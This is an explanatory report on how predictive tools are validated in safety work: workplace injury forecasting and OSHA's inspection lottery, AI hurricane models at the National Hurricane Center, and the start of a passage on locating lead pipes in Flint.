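Commercial tools forecast which sites, shifts or tasks are likely to have injuries. Some look for patterns in incident reports, inspection findings and near misses (events that could have hurt someone but did not). Others forecast dangerous heat or poor air quality, or use video of workers' movements to estimate the strain on their muscles and joints. In the National Safety Council's *Technology Spotlight Predictive Analytics*, 20% of 500 employers surveyed in 2024 said they used such tools. Another 16% were testing them, 29% were considering them and 21% knew nothing about them. The survey covered industries where safety is a major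 concern, so use across all employers is probably lower. Among employees, construction workers reported the most testing or use (44%), followed by workers in manufacturing (39%) and agriculture (33%). One retail employer worried that faulty data could cause the company to miss a hazard it should already have known about.

### Injuries that never reach the log

An injury enters official records only if the worker tells the employer and the employer writes it down and reports it to a regulator or insurer, and some injuries are left out at each step.

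Researchers can estimate how many injuries go unreported by comparing two registers that cover the same workers. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* matched a government register of 70,063 injuries with an insurer's register of 44,075. Both registers contained 31,189 of the injuries, so the government register held about 71% of the insurer's injuries. If it also held 71% of all injuries, the true total would be about 99,000, or 16,000 more than the two registers contained together. After adjusting for workers' sex, age and country of birth, the researchers estimated that 13,522 injuries were in neither register. Under-reporting was 15% among workers in standard jobs and 22.6% among those in precarious jobs, and it rose as jobs became less secure.

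US records have similar gaps. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made* cites a six-state comparison that found federal statistics missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept people off work. Workers' compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health* cites an estimate that workers' compensation in California captured about 75% of such injuries in 2007 and 2008.

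The gap between actual and reported injuries is smaller for serious harm. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* cites a national survey in which 35.9% of injured Australian workers received compensation in 2010, compared with 80% of those who lost more than a week of work. Some workers who received no compensation may have reported their injury without claiming for it, so these figures are only a rough guide to reporting.

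Unrecorded injuries distort a ranking of sites mainly when some sites miss a larger share than others. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a study of US workplace inspections, summarises earlier evidence in its appendix that the share varies. Younger workers and workers in states with less generous compensation are less likely to tell their employers about injuries, and small employers are less likely to report them to the government. Employers record amputations fairly reliably but often miss injuries that develop slowly, such as carpal tunnel syndrome.

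A Minnesota study compared the injury figures that employers sent to the federal government for 2003 with compensation claims and found no systematic under-reporting. However, injuries that workers never mention are missing from both records.

### How an honest site comes to look dangerous

Suppose a company has two sites with 1,000 workers each, and 40 people are injured at each site every year. Workers and supervisors at site A report 90% of injuries. At site B, where people fear getting in trouble for speaking up, they report 45%. The company trains a prediction tool on its injury log and then checks the tool against the next year's log.

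| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries that happen each year | 40 | 40 |
| Share that people report | 90% | 45% |
| Injuries in the log | 36 | 18 |
| Injuries the tool predicts for next year | 36 | 18 |
| Injuries in next year's log | 36 | 18 |

The tool ranks site A, where workers report a larger share of injuries, as twice as risky as site B, and the company's own test shows perfect calibration. Site B would have to become more than twice as dangerous as site A before the tool ranked it higher. If managers at site B persuaded people to report 90% of injuries, the number of logged injuries would double and the tool would raise the site's risk score, even though the site was no more dangerous.

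The company can check for this problem with the Swedish researchers' method. Suppose the first-aid room at site B has treated 20 injuries that belonged in the log, but only nine of them are there. The log then captures about 45% of injuries, and its 18 entries suggest a true total of 40. That estimate assumes that the two records miss injuries independently. A worker who hides an injury from a supervisor may also avoid the first-aid room, in which case the true total is higher than 40.

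The mix of injuries can also suggest underreporting, because people report serious injuries more reliably than minor ones. If each site had eight injuries that led to days off work and reported them all, site A's log would contain 28 minor injuries and site B's only 10. A log with unusually few minor injuries for each serious one is a reason to talk to the workers.

### Too few injuries to test a tool

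Even with complete records, one site has too few injuries to test a tool quickly. The usual US measure of safety, the total recordable incident rate, counts the injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. Companies use the rate to judge managers and choose contractors, often quoting it to two decimal places.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, calculated how much the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) varies by chance alone. If a site with 100 workers averages one recordable injury a year over the long run, it will have none in 37% of years, one in another 37%, and two or more in the remaining 26%. A manager who bought a prediction tool after a year with two injuries and then had a year with none might credit the tool, but the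 site could easily have had the same two years without it.

Larger employers face the same difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, a company had seven recordable injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run rates reasonably consistent with that record, runs from 0.69 to 2.95. A second company had 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8 with an interval from 0.54 to 1.19. The first company's rate is nearly twice the second's, but given these records the two could be equally safe. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to narrow the interval around a rate of 1.0 to between 0.95 and 1.05.

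The researchers also analysed 15 years of monthly records from 10 construction organisations. Their best models predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they concluded that the rate is 96% to 98% random. That conclusion is too strong, because a forecast can miss the exact figure and still be close enough to use. They also found that past rates predicted future rates reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, by which time most companies have changed their managers, methods or kind of work.

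One study found no link between the recordable rate and deaths. If that is right, a tool that predicts recordable injuries well may not help prevent fatal ones. The finding depends on how much data the study had, and its reported 3.26 trillion hours cannot be correct for 10 organisations, because that would mean about 109 million full-time workers. The intended figure was probably 3.26 billion, which would leave far fewer deaths to analyse and make it easier to miss a real link. The study's confidence intervals don't depend on that figure.

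Serious injuries are rarer than recordable ones, so testing a tool's sensitivity to them takes even longer. At a site with two serious injuries a year, the sensitivity measured after one year can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. After five years and 10 injuries, a tool that had flagged eight would have a measured sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%.

The Institute for Work & Health advises employers to gather training data from the worksite where they will use the tool. Local data avoid one kind of skew, but a single site has too few injury records to train or test a model. An employer could instead train on pooled records from many similar sites and use local records to look for obvious mismatches.

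A team can also measure something that happens more often than injuries. In ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), Elif Erkal of the Construction Safety Research Alliance recommends checking whether effective controls are in place for high-energy hazards. A team can make many such checks in a month. These checks are still a stand-in for injuries, so someone has to confirm across many sites that missing controls lead to more harm.

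### A lottery for safety inspections

A regulator that oversees thousands of workplaces has enough injury data to learn from. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) shares responsibility with state agencies for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them. From 1999 to 2014, one of its programmes sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. Each year OSHA used two-year-old data to put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. Local offices often could not visit every workplace on a list, so each office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and OSHA's software chose that many workplaces at random.

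This lottery let Johnson and colleagues measure how inspections affected injuries. The workplaces the software chose were like the others on average, so the researchers could attribute a later difference in injuries to the inspections, within the limits of chance. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because workplaces often get onto such a list after an unusually bad year, and their injuries tend to fall afterwards even without an inspection.

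The researchers followed 16,141 entries on the lists from 2001 to 2010, of which the software had chosen 6,977. They counted injuries that led to days away from work. Over five years, the chosen workplaces had 0.18 (3.8%) fewer of these injuries a year than the others, which averaged 4.62.

The effect of an actual inspection is larger than the effect of being chosen for one, because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Over the five years, inspectors visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, a difference of 50 percentage points. Dividing 3.8% by 0.5 suggests that an inspection cut serious injuries by about 8%. The published estimate is 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years for each inspection.

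Unreported injuries would bias this percentage only if inspections affected reporting. Otherwise, the same share of injuries would be missing from both groups' records. An inspector might push an employer to keep fuller records, or the employer might start hiding injuries to avoid another visit. The result barely changed when the researchers left out workplaces that OSHA had cited for poor record-keeping.

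Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the research, interprets an earlier version more cautiously in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. It reports that serious injuries fell 4% at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, and calls the evidence "highly suggestive" but not yet strong. The result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). That analysis covered one year less and did not correct for inspections in the comparison group, so it probably understated the effect. The later lottery results are statistically significant, but only narrowly.

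### Where machine learning would have sent the inspectors

The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by sending the same number of inspectors to different workplaces on its lists. They trained one model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. A second model, called a causal forest, used the lottery results to find the kinds of workplace where inspections had made the most difference. Both models used past injuries, industry, size, location, earlier inspections and other business records. The researchers trained them on half the lottery workplaces and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits.

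Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the main results from the article:

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Lottery among workplaces with high injury rates two years earlier (the actual programme) | 1.0 times |
| Highest past injuries, averaged over four years | 1.9 times |
| Highest predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
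| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports a possible gain of up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. A four-year average of each site's injuries achieves three-quarters of that improvement without machine learning, because it is less affected by a single unlucky year. Conversable Economist suggests that regulators may therefore prefer a simple rule that they can explain. Employers can ask vendors of commercial products to show that their predictions beat this average, which anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet.

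The models predicted injuries well at workplaces left out of their training. For each additional injury predicted, there were about 1.03 more actual injuries. The predictions accounted for 68% of the variation between workplaces, partly because larger workplaces have more injuries. This result is compatible with the randomness that Hallowell and colleagues describe. A regulator can predict which of several thousand workplaces will have the most injuries over five years, but one company would find it much harder to predict whether next month will be worse than this one.

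All the figures in the table come from old records, and a new targeting rule might change how employers behave. The researchers looked for such a change at workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's primary list. Being above that cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 31 percentage points, but the workplaces that OSHA did not select for inspection had no fewer injuries than those just below it. Managers had little chance to respond, though, because OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list and the cutoff usually changed every year. They might respond to a published formula, either by improving safety or by reporting fewer of their injuries.

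Any rule based on recorded injuries also favours employers that hide them. An article for the Center for Progressive Reform says that OSHA's focus on injury rates leads inspectors to visit many firms that fully comply with the rules and miss dangerous firms that report inaccurately or have been lucky so far. Its author and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania planned to test other warning signs, such as financial trouble and violations of other regulations. As a partial safeguard, OSHA added some workplaces to its list each year because they had not answered its survey or had reported very low injury rates, and inspectors checked their records. Johnson and colleagues left these workplaces out of their analysis.

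### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

The last two rows of the table cover different questions. Suppose a warehouse is likely to have 10 serious injuries next year, but an inspection would prevent only 0.2 of them because the warehouse has already fixed everything an inspector would notice. A factory with unguarded machines is likely to have 6, and an inspection would prevent 1.5 of them. A tool that predicts risk ranks the warehouse first, although inspecting the factory would prevent more injuries.

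In OSHA's case, the two approaches gave almost the same result. One likely reason is that both models used the number of injuries, not the injury rate. If an inspection prevents about 9% of injuries everywhere, it prevents 1.8 at a workplace with 20 expected injuries and 0.45 at one with five. An inspection then prevents the most injuries at the highest-risk workplaces. The results would differ more if some dangerous workplaces could not or would not improve.

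A safety team can check predictions of risk by leaving some sites unvisited and counting their injuries. To check the predicted benefit of a visit, it has to compare groups of visited and unvisited sites, because nobody can observe the same site both with and without a visit in the same year. That comparison is reliable only if a lottery like OSHA's determined which sites were visited.

Johnson and colleagues did this for groups on the lists from 2007 to 2010. Winning the lottery prevented 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year at the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted benefit. The average across all lottery workplaces was about 0.18. The results were similar whether the models were trained on the 2001–2006 lists alone or on all ten years. The difference between choosing workplaces by predicted injuries and by predicted benefit is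 well within the margin of error, so the more complicated model of benefit had no clear advantage.

A company with many sites could run the same kind of test. If its tool flags 60 sites and its safety staff can visit only 30, they can choose the 30 at random and later compare injuries at the visited and unvisited sites. Choosing at random costs almost nothing, but serious injuries are so rare that the company might need several years or help from other firms to get a clear answer.

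### Cameras that score posture

Some tools avoid the shortage of injury data by predicting something other than injuries. In ergonomics, the study of how work strains the body, many products score a worker's posture from a short video. *The Hidden Gaps in AI-Powered Safety Solutions*, written in 2025 for *Occupational Health & Safety* by an ergonomist with 35 years of experience, argues that these scores leave out much of what hurts people.

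The main omission is force. Many of the products compare a worker's posture with a checklist from 1993, and most let the user skip or guess the force measurement. To show why force matters, the ergonomist's team used its own software to calculate the ratio of the demands of opening a file drawer to what workers can safely do. A ratio above 1 means the task is unacceptable.

| Task | Demand divided by capacity |
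|---|---|
| Open an empty drawer | 0.47 |
| Open an empty drawer 25 times | 0.48 |
| Open a full drawer | 1.06 |
| Open a full drawer with two fingers | 1.33 |
| Open a full drawer from the side with two fingers | 2.95 |

According to the article, a video tool that ignores force would give the 25 empty drawers a much higher risk rating than the full one. Such tools also handle twisting and sideways reaching poorly, and clothing or equipment often hides the wrists and hands from the camera. The tools can score only the person and workstation in the video, so a manager cannot use them to find out whether a lower bench would help a shorter worker.

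Vendors usually validate these products by showing that the software measures joint positions accurately. That does not show that a high score predicts injury, and the ergonomist writes that none of the tools has yet met that standard. The ergonomist's team has a commercial interest in older methods, and the article gives no injury data for the team's own software either. A buyer can still ask any vendor for evidence that high scores predict injury. In a convincing test, the vendor would fix the scores in advance and someone independent would then count injuries across many workplaces, with enough serious injuries to give a narrow confidence interval.

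### When an employer ignores a warning

Buying a tool can also change an employer's legal position. US law makes employers responsible for protecting workers from recognised hazards, and they cannot pass that duty to a software vendor. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of a tool that repeatedly flags one area of a site for falls. If the employer does nothing and someone falls, the injured worker's lawyers can use the stored alerts to argue that the employer knew about the danger and accepted it. The firm says punitive damages, where the law allows them, could reach tens of millions of dollars.

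Making a tool less sensitive because it raises too many alerts carries a similar risk, because lawyers may call it wilful blindness. So does using a tool on flagship projects but not on smaller sites. The absence of an alert is also no defence, because a tool may give a task a low score when nobody has been hurt doing it so far, even if the weather or the crew has changed.

These examples are hypothetical. Morgan Lewis cites no decided case, and it sells advice on these problems. But the basic argument does not depend on new law about AI, because a stored warning is evidence of what an employer knew.

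Hindsight increases the employer's legal exposure. At the PPV of 7.5% in the first section's example, there are about 12 false alerts for every correct one. After an injury, a court will look closely at the correct alert and may never hear about the others. An employer that has tracked its PPV can show how likely an alert was to be correct when the supervisor saw it. That record can also count against the employer if a cheap precaution would have been sensible even at a one-in-thirteen chance of injury.

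Morgan Lewis recommends that employers decide in advance which alerts go to a supervisor or stop work, and that they record why they postponed or overrode other alerts. Safety teams can use the same records to check their overrides. The firm also warns of "death by data", in which a system identifies more hazards than anyone can deal with. An employer that raises its alert threshold to keep the number manageable should therefore record why.

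The same legal reasoning complicates silent runs, because a stored warning may concern a shift on which someone is later hurt. An employer can reduce the problem by first scoring past shifts, since no one can still act on those results. Before a live silent run, it can record the test's purpose and end date and name someone outside the test who will see any score that points to immediate danger. It can also keep its existing safety checks in place during the run.

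## AI hurricane forecasts at the US National Hurricane Center

The National Hurricane Center, part of the US National Weather Service, forecasts tropical storms and hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. While a storm is active, the Center issues an official forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's expected position and strongest winds at eight points in time, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Officials use these forecasts to decide whether to evacuate a coast. The Center can compare each forecast with where the storm went within five days, while an employer may wait years for enough injuries to test a prediction tool.

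### How AI models came into use

For decades, forecasters have relied on physics-based models, which start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations of its motion on a supercomputer. An AI weather model starts from the same conditions but applies relationships learned from decades of past weather. Once trained, it can produce a forecast in minutes.

The Center first used AI weather models in live operations in 2025. It worked directly with Google DeepMind on a new hurricane model, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Staff and partners tested the AI tools before forecasters used any of them for operational decisions. DeepMind's model was still experimental that season, and forecasters began to use it alongside their other models as they gained experience.

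Forecasters cannot fully trace why an AI model predicts a particular track. Hogsett says researchers are working on this and may have a more complete answer in a few years. The Center could start using AI models without that answer because it already had a way to measure any model's errors.

### How the Center checks a forecast

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe the procedure, which is the same for human forecasters and for every kind of model:

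1. The Center keeps each forecast as first issued. If forecasters later put out a special advisory, the original still counts.
2. After the storm, specialists review the evidence and settle its "best track", a smoothed record of its position and strength. The Center measures every forecast against this record.
3. A forecast counts only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when forecasters made the forecast and at the time it was for.
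4. The Center compares models only on the same set of forecasts.
5. A model enters the comparison only if it was available at least two-thirds of the time at every forecast length.
6. The Center publishes the results every year, including its own failures. In 2025, it narrowly missed its official target for 48-hour track errors in the Atlantic, with an average of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52.

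Comparing models on the same cases prevents a model from looking good because it produced no forecast for the hard ones. Suppose two models both have an average error of 40 miles on easy forecasts and 100 miles on hard ones. If one ran on 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, its average error would be 52 miles. If the other ran on 50 of each, its average would be 70 miles. The two-thirds rule is needed because a model that often produces no forecast would leave few cases to compare.

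The Center also judges models on the results forecasters had at the time. A physics-based model can take hours to run, and its latest results often arrive after the official forecast is issued. The Center therefore takes the model's previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

An average error in miles does not show whether a season's storms were easy or hard to forecast. The Center therefore also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

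skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For tracks, the baseline model is CLIPER5, short for climatology and persistence. It projects a storm's path from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, one as accurate as CLIPER5 has 0%, and a less accurate one has negative skill. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error at 48 hours was 190.6 nautical miles for CLIPER5 and 53.4 for the official forecast. The official forecast's skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) ÷ 190.6, or 72%.

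The 2025 wind forecasts show why the baseline matters. Official skill rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%, even though the average official error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots, 37% higher than in the previous five years. The error of the equivalent baseline for winds rose more, by 40%, because an unusually large share of the forecasts involved storms that strengthened rapidly. The four-year injury average in the inspection study was a similar baseline for judging machine learning.

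The Center also uses its error record to show uncertainty to the public. Its maps surround the forecast track with a cone, built from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of the errors in its official forecasts over the past five years. The Center can therefore draw the cone without knowing how a model works. For Atlantic forecasts 48 hours ahead, the 2026 circle has a radius of 62 nautical miles.

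### DeepMind and the official forecast in 2025

The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, with average official track errors ranging from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours. The table shows errors in nautical miles for the slightly smaller set of cases on which the Center compared all the models. It leaves out the first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

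| Hours ahead | Cases | CLIPER5 error | Official error | DeepMind error | Official skill | DeepMind skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 41.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 50% | 52% |
| 24 | 170 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 65% | 70% |
| 48 | 135 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 74% | 78% |
| 72 | 103 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 72% | 77% |
| 96 | 78 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 70% | 70% |
| 120 | 59 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 61% | 60% |

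Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's forecasts as slightly ahead of the official ones from 12 to 72 hours. DeepMind led by two to five percentage points in skill, but its average error at 72 hours was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind was ahead from 36 hours onward, and its error at 96 hours was 27% smaller.

Hogsett nevertheless says that the official forecast is "the most skillful and consistent" and surpasses any individual model. That fairly describes the record from 2023 to 2025, when the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the best combinations of models and better than any single model in the comparison. The comparison excluded DeepMind's model because it had only one season of results. For tracks in 2025 alone, Hogsett's claim about skill does not hold at most forecast lengths.

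Forecasters could also see the DeepMind model's output as they wrote the official forecast, so the two were not independent. The table therefore compares the model alone with people who had the model and much other information. One reason they did not match it may be that they were still learning how far to trust it. Another possible reason is that they avoid sudden changes, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. The Center found that its forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of several leading models, but that comparison did not include DeepMind's.

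DeepMind's wind strength forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10, reports that DeepMind beat the official wind forecasts at most forecast lengths. The Center's final figures are less favourable to DeepMind. In the Atlantic, it was ahead from 36 to 60 hours, level at 72 and behind at the other four lengths, though sometimes by only a tenth of a knot. In the eastern Pacific, it was behind at all eight lengths.

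### A model with good tracks and poor winds

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs both a leading physics-based model and an AI model. Local 10 reports that in 2025 the AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than the physics-based model and the official forecast, for the Atlantic and Pacific combined. Its wind forecasts had essentially no skill. A forecaster who trusted them because the track forecasts were good would have badly underestimated the strength of many hurricanes.

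The likely cause is the training data, which came mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather on a grid too coarse to capture a hurricane's small, intense core. Training to minimise average error also makes the model less likely to predict extreme values. DeepMind added historical records of hurricane tracks and winds to its training data, which probably explains its much better results. Coarse grids also make physics-based models less accurate. In 48-hour Atlantic forecasts, the European physics-based model had an average wind error of 24.3 knots, against 22.9 for the baseline, a skill of −6%.

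A larger test also found that AI was better at forecasting tracks than winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) studied ensembles, which are sets of forecasts showing a range of possible outcomes. FGN, a general weather model from DeepMind, forecast storm location better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms around the world in 2025, but its peak winds were still too weak. The test included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so it could not show how often a model predicts a hurricane that never forms.

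In August 2026, the European Centre added a correction to its AI model's winds. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the correction cut the wind error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the model's single forecast, not to the ensembles that forecasters prefer.

### The 2026 season so far

DeepMind has extended its lead in track forecasts. Local 10 cites figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. Its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The best wind forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects for each one's past errors.

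These results provide little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists 10 named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, in October. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. The Center published its report on 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its own full comparison for 2026 is probably months away.

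For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error but was still awkward to use, because its early forecasts shifted erratically while the official forecast track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

### Combining models that make different mistakes

Hogsett values AI models partly because their errors differ from those of physics-based models. If one model puts a storm 40 miles too far east and another 20 miles too far west, their average is 10 miles off. Averaging helps less when models make the same mistakes. For two equally accurate models, the typical error of the average is the error of one model multiplied by √((1 + r) ÷ 2), where r is the correlation between their errors. If each model is typically 50 miles off in the east–west direction,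 the average is typically 35 miles off when their errors are unrelated and 47 miles off when the correlation is 0.8.

In the 2025 Atlantic season, HCCA, which combines forecasts from several models, had smaller track errors than every individual physics-based model in the comparison, at every forecast length. At 48 hours its error was 52.5 nautical miles, against 65.2 for the best of those models. At 120 hours its error was also smaller than those of DeepMind's model and the official forecast.

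A second AI model may add less information than the first. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that several AI models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they learned from the same data. AI and physics-based models can also share errors. DeepMind's hurricane model starts from the European Centre's estimate of current conditions, so a mistake in that estimate can affect both kinds of forecast.

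Forecasters also learn from disagreement between models. In *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Reinhart, a senior specialist at the Center, describes how early forecasts for Imelda split into two groups of tracks, partly because Hurricane Humberto was so close. For the first time, the Center sent an aircraft around two storms on the same flights to collect more data for the models. Imelda still had some of the largest official track errors of the season.

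### Why one good storm proves little

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was DeepMind's best-known success. Hogsett says that AI models identified its likely track and strength very early, but warns against judging a tool by one storm and notes that physics-based models did better on others. Reinhart describes DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa as only comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. The official wind forecasts had smaller errors than those of every model up to 96 hours ahead.

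One storm can also distort a whole season's average error. Local 10 reports that Melissa alone raised the average track error of the main American physics-based model by about 20% to 30% for Atlantic forecasts four to seven days ahead. The model had wrongly forecast that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica.

The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 named storms, and forecasts of the same storm six hours apart often share a mistake. If two models were equally good, a given one would still do better on at least 10 of 13 storms by luck about 5% of the time. FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble in about 37 of 41, which is very unlikely to be luck.

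### Weather outside the training data

A long history of accurate forecasts may not show how a model will handle an event more extreme than any in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this with local heat, cold and wind records set in 2018 and 2020, after the AI models' training data ended. For 2020 alone, they had 162,751 heat records, counting each grid point and time separately. The AI models matched or beat the European physics-based model on ordinary days, but the physics-based model was better on records at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

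Two studies from October 2026 dispute how far that result extends. The AI models in the first test each gave a single forecast, which training had pushed towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 42°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 44°C. The average is 41°C, so a single forecast would not show a record, whereas an ensemble could correctly give a 50% chance of one. Choosing only cases in which a record was broken also favours models that predict extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues had already checked for this bias by repeating the test on cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better.

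*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared physics-based and AI ensembles on land temperatures in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI ensembles still did better on measures that also penalise false alarms.

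In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) also found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold, but results for wind were mixed. For one DeepMind ensemble, about 99% of the improvement in two-day forecasts of heat records came from cases in which no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but almost none of the improvement came from better forecasts of records that did fall.

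Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of 2022's weather, which contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records. Only 317,268 records appeared in both, and the choice of reconstruction changed which model performed better. When checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles performed better, but by a smaller margin. They missed 50% to 52% of station records, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

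The October studies make it hard to argue that AI models in general fail on record heat, but they do not settle the question for hurricanes, which Wessel and colleagues leave open. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and found that AI models forecast hurricane tracks well but intensity poorly. It concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better, though it had little evidence on AI ensembles.

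*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones. The model then could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most powerful class. DeepMind's model succeeded with Melissa, a Category 5 hurricane that tied the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall, but its training data included earlier storms of that class. Its success therefore does not show how it would perform on a hurricane stronger than any on record. Forecasters have good reason to keep using physics-based models as well, even in years when DeepMind's is more accurate.

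### What other safety fields lack

The Center can test a model it does not fully understand because it makes forecasts often and learns the outcomes quickly. People can agree fairly closely on where a hurricane went, while they may disagree about when sepsis began or whether an injury belongs in a log. The best track, which is the Center's after-the-fact estimate of a storm's path, may differ from the storm's exact position at a given moment by 5 to 10 miles or more. That difference matters for a 12-hour forecast but much less for a five-day one. Wind strength is harder to establish, especially when no aircraft is measuring the storm.

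The Center's warnings also do not change a hurricane's course, but a nurse or supervisor who acts on an alert may prevent the harm it predicted.

Public archives let outsiders check the results. Franklin could compare DeepMind's forecasts with the Center's mid-season, and Chalumeau and colleagues downloaded many of the forecasts they tested. Hospitals and employers usually keep their scores and outcomes private, often for good reasons such as patient confidentiality, so outsiders can rarely repeat their tests.

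Safety teams can still adopt much of the Center's procedure. A hospital, for example, can store every score as its AI tool produces it, compare two alarms on the same patients, measure both against a simple baseline and publish the results each year. It would still need a silent run or a comparison group to find out what would have happened without the alarm.

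## Finding lead water pipes in Flint

A service line is the pipe that connects a home to the water main. In many older American neighbourhoods it is made of lead. In April 2014, a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint, Michigan, to water from the Flint River, and officials did not treat the water to stop it corroding the pipes. Residents drank water with raised levels of lead for nearly two years before the authorities dealt with the problem properly. In 2016 the city started a replacement programme called FAST Start, but it did not know which homes had lead pipes.

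A city has to dig to find out what a buried pipe is made of, so it can check predictions only for the homes where it chooses to dig. Child-protection agencies can likewise check predictions only for the families they investigate, while hurricane forecasters find out where every storm went.

### What the city knew

Flint's records consisted of old maps with handwritten notes and more than 100,000 index cards from the basement of the water department. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, compared these records with pipes that crews had since inspected or replaced. Of 1,489 homes recorded as having copper lines, only 1,115 (75%) had copper all the way from the main to the house. Of 84 homes recorded simply as lead, 24 (29%) had copper throughout. The records gave no material for another 2,034 homes, and 93% of those lacked a full copper line. Crews had mostly dug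 where they expected lead, so the records may have been more accurate for the rest of the city.

The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, built a model that estimated the chance of a hazardous line at each address. A line counted as hazardous if it was made of lead or galvanised steel, which cities replace because it can collect lead from a lead pipe upstream. The model combined the city's records with property data, water tests and the results of earlier digs. A home's age, value and location were the most useful inputs. A second layer adjusted the estimates by voting precinct, relying more on the citywide pattern where a precinct had few digs.

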